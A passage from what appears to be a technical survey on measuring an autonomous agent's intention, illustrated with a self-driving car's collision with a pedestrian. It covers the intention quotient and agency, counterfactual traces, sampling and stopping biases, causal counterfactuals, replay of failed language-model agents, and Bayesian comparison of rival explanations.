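Suppose the car passes through three states before the collision. In the third, the pedestrian is right in front of it, and almost nothing the car does can prevent the collision.

| State | Minimum | Agent | Maximum | Agent − minimum | Agency | Quotient |
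|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Sum | | | | 0.82 | 1.05 | |

The trace quotient is 0.82 ÷ 1.05, or 0.78. A plain average of the three quotients would be 0.66, because it would give the third state as much weight as the others. Mean agency is 1.05 ÷ 3, or 0.35. The thresholds from the pedestrian study are 0.75 for the quotient and 0.5 for agency. The quotient is high enough for a finding of intention but agency is too low, so the verdict is "not enough evidence".

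The verdict also depends on where the analyst ends the trace. If it stops after the second state, the quotient is 0.80 ÷ 1.00, or 0.80, and mean agency is exactly 0.5, which is enough for a verdict of "evidence of intentional behaviour". In the formal setting, however, the trace ends in the outcome set, so the collision is its last state. Every policy has a probability of 1 there, so agency is zero. Adding the collision as a fourth state therefore leaves the quotient at 0.78 but lowers mean agency to 0.26.

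The analyst should therefore also choose the start and end of the trace in advance. The trace could, for example, begin when the pedestrian first comes within a certain distance and stop when agency falls below a small value. Cano Córdoba also defines both measures for sets of states that don't form a trace. An analyst who wants to know how a car generally behaves around walls could use all the states near a wall.

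### How the comparison policies change the result

Suppose that at one state the minimum is 0.2, the agent's probability is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.8, which puts the car exactly in the middle of the range. Its manufacturer argues that the most cautious policies in the comparison are unreasonable, because nobody drives at walking pace down an empty street. The pedestrian's lawyers argue that the most aggressive policies are just as unreasonable, because no car on sale drives like that. The invented numbers below show how each exclusion could change the car's position in the range.

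| Policies left out | Minimum | Agent | Maximum | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The most cautious | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| The most aggressive | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The car drives the same way in every row. Leaving out cautious policies can lower its quotient but not raise it, and leaving out aggressive ones can raise it but not lower it. Both sides therefore have an interest in what counts as reasonable driving.

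The agency threshold gives some protection against this, because leaving policies out can never increase agency. With a threshold of 0.5, this state gives neither side evidence about intention, because the exclusions that move the quotient to 0.14 and 0.75 also reduce agency to 0.35 and 0.40, respectively. With a threshold of 0.3, however, the manufacturer's comparison would give evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and the comparison made by the pedestrian's lawyers would give evidence of intentional behaviour.

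A comparison rule that refers to the situation, such as the 15-metre rule, is easier to defend than one that refers to the result, because an analyst can explain why a car should not stop on an empty road without knowing how the rule affects the quotient. It is still sensible to repeat the calculation with one or two other reasonable rules and report how much the result changes.

### Three possible verdicts

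Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the trace's agency and quotient with the thresholds and reach one of three verdicts:

- **Evidence of intentional behaviour**: agency reaches its threshold, and the quotient is at or above the upper limit.
- **Evidence of non-intentional behaviour**: agency reaches its threshold, and the quotient is at or below the lower limit.
- **Not enough evidence**: agency is below its threshold, or the quotient lies between the two limits.

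To get a verdict of non-intentional behaviour with a lower limit of 0.25, the car has to drive almost as safely as the safest comparison policy. A car that pays no attention to pedestrians would often fall between the lower and upper limits, even though it has no intention of hitting anyone.

Cano Córdoba proves that if the analyst asks about avoiding the collision instead of reaching it, agency stays the same and the quotient becomes 1 minus its old value, because the policy most likely to hit the pedestrian is also the one least likely to avoid them. The car in the worked example has a quotient of 0.78 for hitting the pedestrian and so 0.22 for avoiding them. With symmetrical limits of 0.25 and 0.75, evidence that a car did not intend to hit the pedestrian is the same as evidence that it intended to avoid them, even though in ordinary language someone can easily have neither intention.

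"Not enough evidence" can mean that the car had little influence over whether it hit the pedestrian, or that it had plenty and used it neither to hit nor to avoid them. An analyst should always report which condition failed, because the two cases call for different responses. When agency is low, the analyst should look for situations where the car's choices matter more. When agency is high and the quotient falls between the limits, analysing more cases may not change the verdict. The quotient for a reckless driver that the researchers built stayed between the limits even after 100 traces.

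### The first result for the pedestrian crash

For the observed trace of the crash, Cano Córdoba and colleagues calculated a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18. They reached no verdict because agency was far below its threshold of 0.5. The quotient was also just below its upper threshold of 0.75, but lowering that threshold slightly would still not have produced a verdict.

Multiplying the two numbers gives the average amount by which the car's collision probability exceeded the minimum, about 0.13. At a typical state in the trace, the car was roughly 13 percentage points more likely to hit the pedestrian than it would have been under the safest comparison policy, and 5 points less likely than under the most dangerous one. The 13-point difference is real, but an unlucky combination of a late braking policy and a wet road might produce one just as large.

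The way the researchers cut the trace probably does not explain the low agency. Their chart of the trace shows six states. If the last is the collision, where agency is zero, the average over the other five is still only about 0.22. The puddle is a more likely cause.

The researchers built this car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, so a verdict of "evidence of non-intentional behaviour" would have been badly wrong. Returning no verdict is reasonable for such a weak trace. But the example is a weak test, because the researchers made both the car and the trace by hand to illustrate the method. They then added counterfactual traces, which raised both numbers above their thresholds.

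### Why the quotient is not a probability of intention

A quotient of 0.78 means that the car's collision probability was 78% of the way from the lowest available value to the highest, not that there is a 78% chance that the car intended the collision.

Two cars in the three-state model show why it is misleading to read the quotient as the probability that the agent intended the collision. One picks brake, coast or accelerate at random, with equal odds. Its collision probability is the average of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.47, which gives a quotient of 0.56. The other always accelerates because it is in a hurry, and has a quotient of 1. Neither car intends to hit the pedestrian, but that reading would imply a 56% chance that the first does and certainty that the second does.

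Agency can be misread in a similar way. An agency of 0.5 means that the choice of policy can change the probability of a collision by 50 percentage points. Cano Córdoba describes the quotient as the amount of evidence and agency as "the confidence level of the assessment". This description helps explain their roles, but agency is not a confidence level in the statistical sense, because it doesn't measure how often analysts who reach a verdict at that level are right.

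To calculate a probability of intention, an analyst would need to know how often cars with different goals get a quotient like this one, and how common such cars are. The formula includes neither figure. The researchers do not always distinguish evidence of intention from a finding of intention. Their poster states that a collision is "considered intentional" once the quotient reaches the upper limit, while the paper and the thesis claim only evidence of intentional behaviour.

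### Commitment along a trace

The trace quotient doesn't depend on the order of the states. If the car in the worked example had passed through the same states in reverse, its quotient would still be 0.78. But order matters in many theories of intention, because someone who intends something usually sticks to it. The thesis draws on a theory by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque in which an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it.

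Cano Córdoba turns this idea into a condition on the trace. The agent is committed to an outcome if, from some state onwards, its quotient stays at or above a fairly high threshold whenever the outcome is still open. An outcome is open if the maximum is above a second threshold, close to zero, and the minimum is below 1 minus that threshold. In symbols, with δ_I for the high threshold and δ_B for the one close to zero, there must be a state *k* such that at every state from *k* onwards:

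if maximum > δ_B and minimum < 1 − δ_B, then quotient ≥ δ_I

The agent may therefore give up once success has become very unlikely, or turn to something else once it is almost certain. In the worked example, three states precede the collision, and δ_I is set at 0.7. The quotients at the first two states, 0.75 and 0.83, are high enough, but the third, 0.40, is not. Whether the car counts as committed therefore depends on whether the collision was still open at the third state. If δ_B is 0.15, the collision was no longer open, because the minimum of 0.90 is above 0.85, and the car counts as committed from the start. If δ_B is 0.05, the collision was still open, and the car does not count as committed.

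The definition has a more serious problem when the trace ends in a collision, as it does in every case the method is meant for. At the collision state the minimum is 1, so the outcome is no longer open and the condition holds automatically. An analyst can choose that state as *k*, and then any car that has hit someone counts as committed, however carefully it drove. An analyst could avoid this by requiring the outcome to be open at *k* and for several states afterwards, and by reporting how early in the trace *k* occurs.

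Commitment and the trace quotient can also disagree. The thesis illustrates the quotient with a hypothetical agent that pursues an outcome at almost every state, then moves close to the minimum at the last one. The quotient stays high, and Cano Córdoba comments that the last move is "too little and too late to exonerate the agent". But if the outcome was still open at that point, the agent fails the test of commitment. The quotient seems more useful in such a case, since a driver who aims at a pedestrian for five seconds and brakes in the last half-second does not deserve a much better verdict.

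Cano Córdoba explains the two exceptions by the agent's beliefs about its chances, but the formula uses probabilities from the analyst's model. A car that wrongly believes the pedestrian is already out of reach might give up while the model still shows a good chance of a collision, and would then look uncommitted.

### Two measures that need different inputs

Calculating the quotient requires the agent's policy, a model of the environment and a named outcome. An investigator may not have all three. Other researchers have proposed measures that require less access to the agent but far more recorded behaviour.

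In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) work entirely from observation. They record an agent many times, simplify each situation to a short list of facts, and count how often the agent takes each action and how often each outcome follows. From these counts they build a policy graph, which links situations by estimated probabilities. A person then suggests a "desire", meaning an action that the agent might want to carry out in a certain kind of situation. They define the agent's intention in a given situation as the probability that it will go on to fulfil that desire. The user decides how high this probability must be before attributing an intention to the agent.

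The method was tested on Overcooked-AI, a game in which two agents cook and serve soup, using 1,500 recorded episodes of up to 400 steps for each graph. In one situation, an agent stood in front of a finished pot holding a dish, and its measured intention to serve the soup was 0.505, barely above the threshold of 0.5. The graph helped to explain this low value. The other agent was near the plates and might have been about to fetch one, and the first agent often gave up serving and left the job to its partner.

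This number corresponds to the agent's probability in the quotient, without the minimum and maximum, so it is a poor guide to blame when the agent has little influence. At the third state of the worked example, it would be 0.92, well above the threshold, although even the safest policy had a collision probability of 0.90. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues partly allow for this when they explain a single action, because they attribute the action to a desire only if it could make fulfilling that desire more likely. They aim to explain and predict behaviour, and the plain probability may be all a user needs for that.

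A policy graph built from a single crash would be useless. Each situation would have occurred once and led to the next one once, so every estimated probability would be 1, and the car would appear to fully intend whatever it did.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, do not ask the analyst to name a goal at all. They start from neuroscientific work on human intention and propose five measures, which an analyst would calculate from a record of the agent's actions and the events around it:

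- **Conflict**: how uncertain the next action remains once the analyst knows the current events.
- **Control**: how far the agent acts in ways that individual events made less likely, as someone does who walks past a banknote on the way to work.
- **Memory**: how much past actions reveal about the next one.
- **Endogeny**: whether the action is more than a reaction to a single event. No event on its own should add much to a prediction of what the agent does next.
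- **Complexity**: how much the events reveal about the next action when taken together, beyond what they reveal separately.

An intentional action should score high on all five. The account has not yet been validated empirically, but it does make predictions. For instance, Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model of the world to show more memory and complexity than agents that react by reflex.

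Applied to the crash, these measures could at most show that the car's actions were intentional in general. They could not show that it intended the collision, because they reveal little about the agent's goal. They might also contradict the quotient. The car in the pedestrian study always takes the same action in the same state. If the record of events includes everything in that state, the next action is never uncertain and conflict is zero, no matter how strongly the car intends to hit someone.

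| Measure | Recorded behaviour | Access to the agent | Environment model | Named outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | One trace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intention quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | One trace | Yes, its policy | Yes | Yes |
| Policy graph (Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues) | Many episodes | No | No, estimated from the recordings | Yes |
| Five measures (Pandžić and colleagues) | A long record of actions and events | No | No | No |

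An investigator who cannot get the car's software but has months of recordings from identical cars could combine two of these approaches. They could build a policy graph from the recordings to estimate how such cars behave in each situation, then use that estimate in place of the policy when calculating the quotient. The minimum and maximum would still have to come from an environment model, because the recordings show only what these cars did. The estimate would also be useless for any situation the cars had never encountered.

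## Adding counterfactual cases

The observed trace of the crash gave a quotient of 0.73 but an agency of only 0.18, too low for a verdict. An analyst who has the car's policy can also examine how the car behaves when the road is dry, or when no truck hides the pedestrian. The analyst builds *counterfactual traces*, which are variants of the observed trace with some circumstances changed, and recalculates both measures with these included.

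### Three ways to build a counterfactual trace

Cano Córdoba describes three ways to build such traces, each requiring less expert input than the one before.

The first method is to have an expert pose counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been in a different condition. The analyst turns each question into a trace in the environment model. An expert can pick out the cases that matter, but the work is slow, and an expert hired by one side may choose questions that favor that side.

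The second is to vary the fixed circumstances automatically. The environment model describes each state by a list of variables, which the analyst sorts into two groups. *Integral* variables make up the sequence of events, such as the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. *Peripheral* variables stay the same throughout, such as the position of the truck and the size of the puddle. The analyst keeps the integral variables at their recorded values and changes the peripheral ones within set limits. (These are the thesis's meanings. In the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used the two words the other way round, so that "integral" variables were the ones to change.)

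Each step in a variant made this way must be possible, and the last state must be in the outcome set, so every variant still ends in a collision. A step counts as possible if any action could have produced it, even one that this car would never choose. For example, even if the car would brake as soon as it saw a pedestrian, a variant without the truck still has it approaching at the recorded speeds. A counterfactual trace is therefore a list of situations, not a prediction of what the car would have done in the changed world. For each situation, the analyst calculates how likely the car would be to hit the pedestrian if it drove itself from there.

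The third way uses a distance between states. The analyst keeps any possible trace that ends in a collision and stays within a set distance of the observed trace at every step. For example, the car might be a metre further back or slightly slower. If there is no obvious way to measure distance, the analyst can use a *bisimulation distance*, which is derived from the environment model and depends mainly on how similar the transitions from two states are. These distances take a lot of computation, and Cano Córdoba warns that users may find it hard to see why two states count as close. This would be a serious drawback in court, where somebody has to explain why a case resembles the crash.

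### The results for the crash

The researchers used the second method for the crash, and varied five circumstances:

| Circumstance | In the crash | Range for the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness factor (1 is dry) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Hesitancy factor (higher is less careful) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
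| Truck blocks the view | Yes | Yes or no |

They drew five variants at random, added them to the observed trace, and recalculated the quotient and agency for the whole set. If there was still no verdict, they drew five more, up to a limit of 100 traces. These are the averages over five runs of this loop:

| Traces | Quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the crash alone) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
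| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The quotient passed its threshold of 0.75 with the first five variants. The loop continued because agency was still too low, and stopped at 21 traces, when agency reached 0.5. The verdict, reached after a little over five minutes of computing, was "evidence of intentional behaviour".

Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three hand-built drivers. The first is the car from the crash, an opportunistic attacker. The second is reckless and ignores where the pedestrian is. The third is cautious.

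| Driver | Traces | Quotient | Agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic attacker | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

Nobody could confidently tell the three drivers apart from the observed trace alone. A single variant with high agency was enough to separate them clearly. The variants with the most agency generally had a short, only slightly slippery stretch of road, a careless pedestrian and no truck.

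The scores match how the researchers designed the drivers. This is an encouraging but limited test, because they made all three drivers for one scenario and did not compare the scores with human judgements of the same driving. Cano Córdoba writes that a more thorough validation would need an experiment in which people say how intentional each driver's behaviour seems.

### The car's disposition and this collision

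The average agency rose to 0.50 because the car had more control in the added traces. Its agency on the wet street on the day of the crash is still 0.18, however many dry streets the analyst adds.

The actual crash also has very little effect on the final quotient. The thesis's formula for sets of states weights each state in proportion to its agency. The 21 traces are equally long and have a mean agency of 0.50, so their total weight is 21 × 0.50 = 10.5. The crash contributes 0.18 of this, or less than 2 per cent, and the rest comes from the counterfactual traces.

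The finding therefore concerns the car's disposition, or how it tends to drive on streets like this one. It doesn't establish that the car caused this particular collision on purpose. People can have a harmful disposition and still cause the harm by accident, as Louis did when he ran over the uncle he was on his way to kill.

Disposition is better evidence about software than about people, though, because a person may act out of character, while the policy in this study always takes the same action in the same state. If the manufacturer has kept the exact software, the analyst can test the same policy that was driving. It is still uncertain how much the policy's choices mattered on the day, and only the observed trace gives evidence about that.

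A regulator deciding whether to recall this model of car mainly needs to know its disposition, since thousands of identical cars are driving on other streets. A court deciding this pedestrian's case also needs the figures for the crash. An analyst can serve both by reporting the figures for the crash (a quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18) separately from those for the twenty variants (about 0.84 and 0.52).

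### Three sources of bias

#### Favouring cases with high agency

The method lets the analyst favour variants with high agency. This is reasonable because a car's choices are better evidence of its intention when they have more effect on the outcome. But the agency threshold is meant to prevent verdicts when the car had little influence, and an analyst who selects variants for their agency can easily meet it.

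This selection can also change the quotient. Suppose a car behaves differently on wet and dry streets:

| Street | Share of possible variants | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Dry | 20% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If the analyst draws variants in these proportions, agency is 0.32 and the quotient is 0.60, which gives no verdict. If half of the variants are dry streets, agency rises to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.78, and the result for the same car counts as "evidence of intentional behaviour".

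An analyst can fix this by deciding in advance how much each kind of variant should count. To get enough dry streets to measure them precisely, the analyst can still make half the variants dry and half wet, then weight the traces afterwards. Each dry trace gets a weight of 0.4 (20% ÷ 50%) and each wet trace a weight of 1.6 (80% ÷ 50%), which brings agency back to 0.32 and the quotient back to 0.60.

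Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that they drew their variants uniformly from the ranges, but their averages are hard to square with uniform draws. For agency to rise from 0.18 to 0.33, the first five variants must have had a mean agency of about 0.36. By the same arithmetic, each of the next three batches averaged about 0.57, and the 100 traces for the reckless driver averaged 0.64. Agency does not depend on which car is driving, so uniform draws should produce batches with similar averages. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the spread between runs is small. The program may have favoured high-agency variants, or there may be a harmless reason missing from both publications. It is worth checking the released code before relying on the 21-trace result.

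#### Keeping only traces that end in the outcome

Every variant has to end in a collision, so the analyst never sees encounters in which nobody was hurt, and some of these may be the most revealing. Cano Córdoba points out that an attacker would drive very differently while the pedestrian was still far from crossing, because it would wait for them to become vulnerable, whereas a reckless driver would not care. Suppose a car creeps along behind the truck until someone steps out, then accelerates and narrowly misses them. This behaviour is strong evidence about the car's goal, but the method leaves it out.

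The rule also puts careful cars in situations they would have avoided. A car that always slows down near pedestrians still starts at the recorded speed, a few metres from someone in the road. The cautious driver got a low score anyway, so the effect is not always large.

To avoid this bias, an analyst can let the car drive itself from the same starting point in each changed world and keep every trace, including those without a collision. The analyst can calculate the quotient and agency for all of them, since neither requires a collision. Reporting collisions and safe encounters separately would also help, because a car that scores high in both has a more consistent tendency than one that scores high only right before impact.

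#### Stopping when a threshold is crossed

The loop checks the result after each batch and stops as soon as it reaches a verdict, so a borderline car has many chances to cross a threshold by luck.

Suppose a car has ample agency and a true average quotient of exactly 0.75, and that the batches scatter symmetrically around this value. If the analyst fixes the number of traces in advance, the measured average will be above 0.75 about half the time. If the analyst looks after each of 20 batches and stops at the first success, the average will cross the threshold at some point about 87% of the time. (By a standard result on random walks, the probability of staying below it at all 20 looks is C(40, 20) ÷ 4²⁰, or about 0.13.)

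This bias favours reaching a verdict over reaching none, but it doesn't always work against the car, because the loop also stops when it finds evidence of non-intentional behaviour. The bias probably did not produce the published result for the attacker, whose quotient was well above the threshold when the loop stopped. Agency had only just reached 0.5 by then, but it was higher in the reckless driver's longer run.

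The simplest remedy is to fix the number of traces in advance, use the same number for every car, and ignore any verdict reached before all of them have been analysed. Each batch took little more than a minute here, so always analysing 100 traces would have added little time. When traces take much longer, an analyst can check the results early but set stricter thresholds for those checks, as medical researchers do when they check a trial before it ends.

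### Fresh reruns and true counterfactuals

A court may also want to know whether this pedestrian would have escaped if the car had braked. To answer this, the analyst has to change the car's action and keep everything else as it was, including how chance events turned out. A rerun also changes the action, but it lets those chance events play out again.

Suppose that braking and coasting each avoid a collision half the time, and that the car coasted and hit the pedestrian. Chance works like a coin that lands before the car acts. Here are two streets that fit these figures:

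| Street | Coin | If the car coasts | If the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | No collision | No collision |
| A | Tails | Collision | Collision |
| B | Heads | No collision | Collision |
| B | Tails | Collision | No collision |

On street A, the coin determines whether the pedestrian looks up and steps back in time. If they do, they are safe whatever the car does. On street B, the coin determines how fast the pedestrian walks. A fast walker reaches the car's lane just as a coasting car arrives, and a slow walker reaches it just as a braking car arrives.

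Since the car coasted and hit the pedestrian, the coin must have landed on tails. Braking would therefore have failed on street A but saved the pedestrian on street B. Yet the two streets have the same transition probabilities. A car that brakes in a rerun avoids the collision half the time on either street, so no number of reruns can distinguish them.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that this problem affects Markov decision processes (MDPs) in general. To compute a true counterfactual, one must infer the hidden chance factors from what happened, change the action, and work out the result with the same chance factors. This requires a *structural causal model*, which specifies how each outcome depends on the action and those factors. The paper says that "simply knowing the MDP is insufficient", since many such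 models can fit the same transition probabilities and still give different answers.

An analyst who wants a single answer has to add an assumption. Oberst and Sontag propose *counterfactual stability*, meaning that the outcome would have been different only if the other action raised the probability of some other outcome relative to the probability of the one that occurred. Braking and coasting give the same outcome probabilities here, so stability implies that the pedestrian would have been hit anyway, as on street A. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same type of model to avoid several possible answers. The assumption is a reasonable default, but no data can test it, and it would be wrong on street B.

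Another approach is to report the whole range of possible answers. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate bounds that also account for uncertainty in transition probabilities estimated from limited data. They note that without assumptions such as stability, the bounds tend to be loose or run from 0 to 1, as they do for the two streets.

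Sometimes the range is informative even without such assumptions. In the three-state model, the probability of a collision is 0.5 if the car coasts and 0.3 if it brakes. Suppose the car coasted and hit the pedestrian. Braking fails with a probability of only 0.3, so it must succeed in at least 0.2 of the 0.5 in which coasting fails. The probability that braking would have saved the pedestrian is at least 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4, and could be as high as 1. Assuming that braking never causes a collision that coasting would have avoided, it is exactly 0.4.

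Fresh reruns are usually enough for a question about intention, because the analyst wants to know how the car tends to choose. True counterfactuals matter for causation. Oberst and Sontag give the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant must show that proper care would have prevented the injury. The 21-trace result does not establish causation in this sense. A manufacturer could accept it as evidence that the car tends to drive at pedestrians and still argue that the pedestrian would have been hit whatever the car did.

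When the agent is software, investigators can at least recover the randomness in its choices. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and whoever runs it can store the random numbers and reuse them. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) tests this on an agent that configures a mobile network from an operator's written instructions. To predict what would have happened if the operator had given a different instruction, the method reuses the agent's random numbers and infers the chance conditions in the network from how it behaved the first time.

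The "real" network in this experiment was also a simulation, so the researchers could find the true answer by running it again with the same random seed. When Farzaneh and colleagues predicted data speeds, their method had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the network and 0.33 for a fresh run of a simplified simulator. An imperfect simulator that accounted for the original run's randomness was therefore more accurate than the actual system with new randomness. Developers can make investigations easier by storing random seeds along with actions.

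### Questions about the program's code

Judson and colleagues don't use an environment model. Their tool determines what the car would decide in a given situation but doesn't predict what would happen next, so it doesn't need probabilities for the road or the pedestrian.

The investigator starts from the situation in the car's log and lets some of the values, such as another car's position, vary within a range. The investigator can then ask whether the car would wait in at least one of these counterfactual situations (a *might* question) or in all of them (a *would* question). The range excludes the logged situation, so the crash itself cannot determine the answer. The tool writes every path that the program could take as a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which proves the answer. The solver also supplies an example when the answer to a *might* question is yes, and an exception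 when the answer to a *would* question is no.

Two counterfactual questions are enough to distinguish the reasonable, impatient and pathological cars at the intersection. The first is whether the car might have waited if the turn signal had been different. Only the reasonable car might have, so if the answer is yes, the investigator can skip the second question. The second is whether the car would have waited if it had arrived first, and a yes identifies the pathological car. A rule that considers only collisions would exclude this second case, because the car waits and no collision has happened.

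Judson and colleagues also examined a program that put a patient in the wrong health-risk category. Its decision tree was correct, but the surrounding code used it incorrectly, so an analyst who studied the tree alone would have found nothing wrong. An analyst could miss a similar error in the car by translating only its neural network into a policy and leaving out the code that feeds sensor readings to the network.

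A proof covers the whole range of situations, so there is no sample to bias. But the investigator still chooses the range and the questions, and decides when to stop. Someone who stops as soon as the answers suit them creates the same problem as the five-at-a-time loop, so investigators should disclose every question they asked. The answers also don't include probabilities, so a "yes" to a "might" question could depend on a single odd situation that would almost never arise on a road.

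### Replaying failed language-model agents

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, change the agent's action but keep its circumstances the same. They gave language-model agents office tasks at a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries, and collected 62 runs by agents that failed the same task repeatedly. Another model then read the record of each failed run, chose one step, and proposed a different action for it. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times, with random choices that may differ each time.

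An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. To allow for this, Canale and Soulis also ran a placebo, in which they restored the same state, repeated the agent's original action, and let the agent continue five times. A proposed correction's score is its success rate minus the placebo's.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but did not send a complete email. When the researchers replaced the email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the placebo, so this correction scored 80 points. Another model proposed a different refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of the five placebo runs, so this correction scored −60. Without the placebo, the second correction would have seemed useless rather than harmful.

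The researchers tested 13 models on the 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and there were five failures that no model could solve. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time.

An analyst who samples a car's behaviour in a simulator needs the same type of control. If the car misses the pedestrian in four out of five reruns without the truck, this means little until the analyst knows how often it misses them with the truck there. Exact calculations in an environment model avoid this problem because they already average over chance outcomes.

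A correction can work without identifying the original mistake. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would fix the run. Similarly, either braking 15 metres from the crosswalk or approaching it more slowly might have saved the pedestrian, but whether the car intended to hit them depends on why it did neither.

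## Comparing intention with its rival explanations

The car did not brake. An attacker would usually drive like that, but so would many reckless cars and a few careful ones. What the failure shows about the car depends on how often each kind of car fails to brake, and on how common each kind was to begin with. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

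The *prior odds* are how probable one explanation is relative to another before the analyst considers the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*. If the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the evidence is five times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, the posterior odds are 5 to 10.

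The probability of an action under intention has to be compared with its probability under a rival explanation. Suppose nine attackers in ten fail to brake. If nine careful cars in ten also fail, because the truck hides the pedestrian until it is too late, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the failure is no evidence of an attack. If careful cars hardly ever fail, the failure is good evidence for an attack over careful driving, though perhaps still poor evidence for an attack over reckless driving. A claim of "strong evidence of intention" is therefore incomplete until the analyst names the rival explanation.

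### Why low agency usually means weak evidence

Suppose the street is so slippery that an attacker hits the pedestrian with probability 0.95 and a careful driver with probability 0.80. The likelihood ratio for a collision is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, so a collision raises the odds of an attack only slightly, from 1:100 to about 1.2:100.

For any two comparison policies, this ratio can't exceed the maximum collision probability divided by the minimum, which equals 1 + (agency ÷ minimum). On the flooded road, where the probabilities run from 0.58 to 0.60, the limit is 1.03.

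The limit also shows when an agency threshold can mislead. If a collision has probability 0.01 under the safest policy and 0.10 under the most dangerous, agency is only 0.09, far below the pedestrian study's threshold of 0.5, yet a collision is ten times as probable under the most dangerous policy. Low agency makes a collision weak evidence of intention only when the collision was fairly likely whatever the car did, so an analyst should look at the ratio of the two probabilities as well as the agency.

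If the log shows what the car did, including its braking, the collision adds no further evidence about the car's goal. Once the state and the action are known, the goal doesn't affect what happens next. In the three-state model, an accelerating attacker and an accelerating commuter each hit the pedestrian six times in ten. These probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio, so the ratio for the whole trace is the product of the ratios for the separate actions, each calculated given the earlier ones.

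### One failure to brake

The car may be an attacker that tries to hit pedestrians, a reckless car that ignores them, or a careful car that tries to avoid them. The table below applies invented figures for these three explanations to 100,000 cars that each meet one pedestrian.

| Kind of car | Prior probability | Probability of failing to brake | Cars | Cars that fail to brake | Share of all failures |
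|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.001 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.9% |
| Reckless | 0.099 | 0.5 | 9,900 | 4,950 | 51.9% |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.05 | 90,000 | 4,500 | 47.2% |

The failure is 18 times as likely from an attacker as from a careful car (0.9 ÷ 0.05). But there were 900 careful cars for every attacker, so the odds of an attacker against a careful car are now 18 to 900, or 1 to 50. The probability of an attacker has risen from 0.1% to about 1%.

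The probability of recklessness rises far more, from about 10% to 52%. An analyst who compared the attacker only with the careful car would correctly report a ratio of 18 but miss recklessness, the most probable explanation. The ratio for an attacker against a reckless car is only 1.8.

Comparing "attacker" with "not an attacker" avoids choosing a specific rival, but the resulting ratio depends on the mix of reckless and careful cars. The ratio here is about 9.5, because 9,450 of the 99,900 other cars fail to brake, and that rate is an average over both kinds. The ratio therefore includes assumptions about prior probabilities, even though it looks like a measurement of the evidence alone.

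In a real case, the analyst could estimate the chance of failing to brake by running many cars of each kind through the same scene. The three drivers that Cano Córdoba compared had clearly different intention quotients, but one driver of each kind is too few to tell how often a reckless car would score as high as an attacker. The priors are even harder to estimate because nobody has counted the attackers among self-driving cars. A prior of 1 in 1,000 is probably much too high.

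### Repeating the test

Now suppose investigators put the car back in the same situation several times and it fails to brake every time. If the runs are independent once the kind of car is known, the analyst can multiply the ratios together:

| Failures in a row | Attacker | Reckless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | Under 0.01% |
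| 10 | 78% | 22% | Practically 0 |

The careful car soon becomes an unlikely explanation, since each failure counts 18 to 1 against it. Each failure favours the attacker over the reckless car by only 1.8 to 1, but ten failures favour the attacker by 357 to 1, which is enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 99.

These results are very sensitive to the inputs. If reckless cars fail to brake eight times in ten instead of five, the probability of an attacker after ten failures drops from 78% to 3%.

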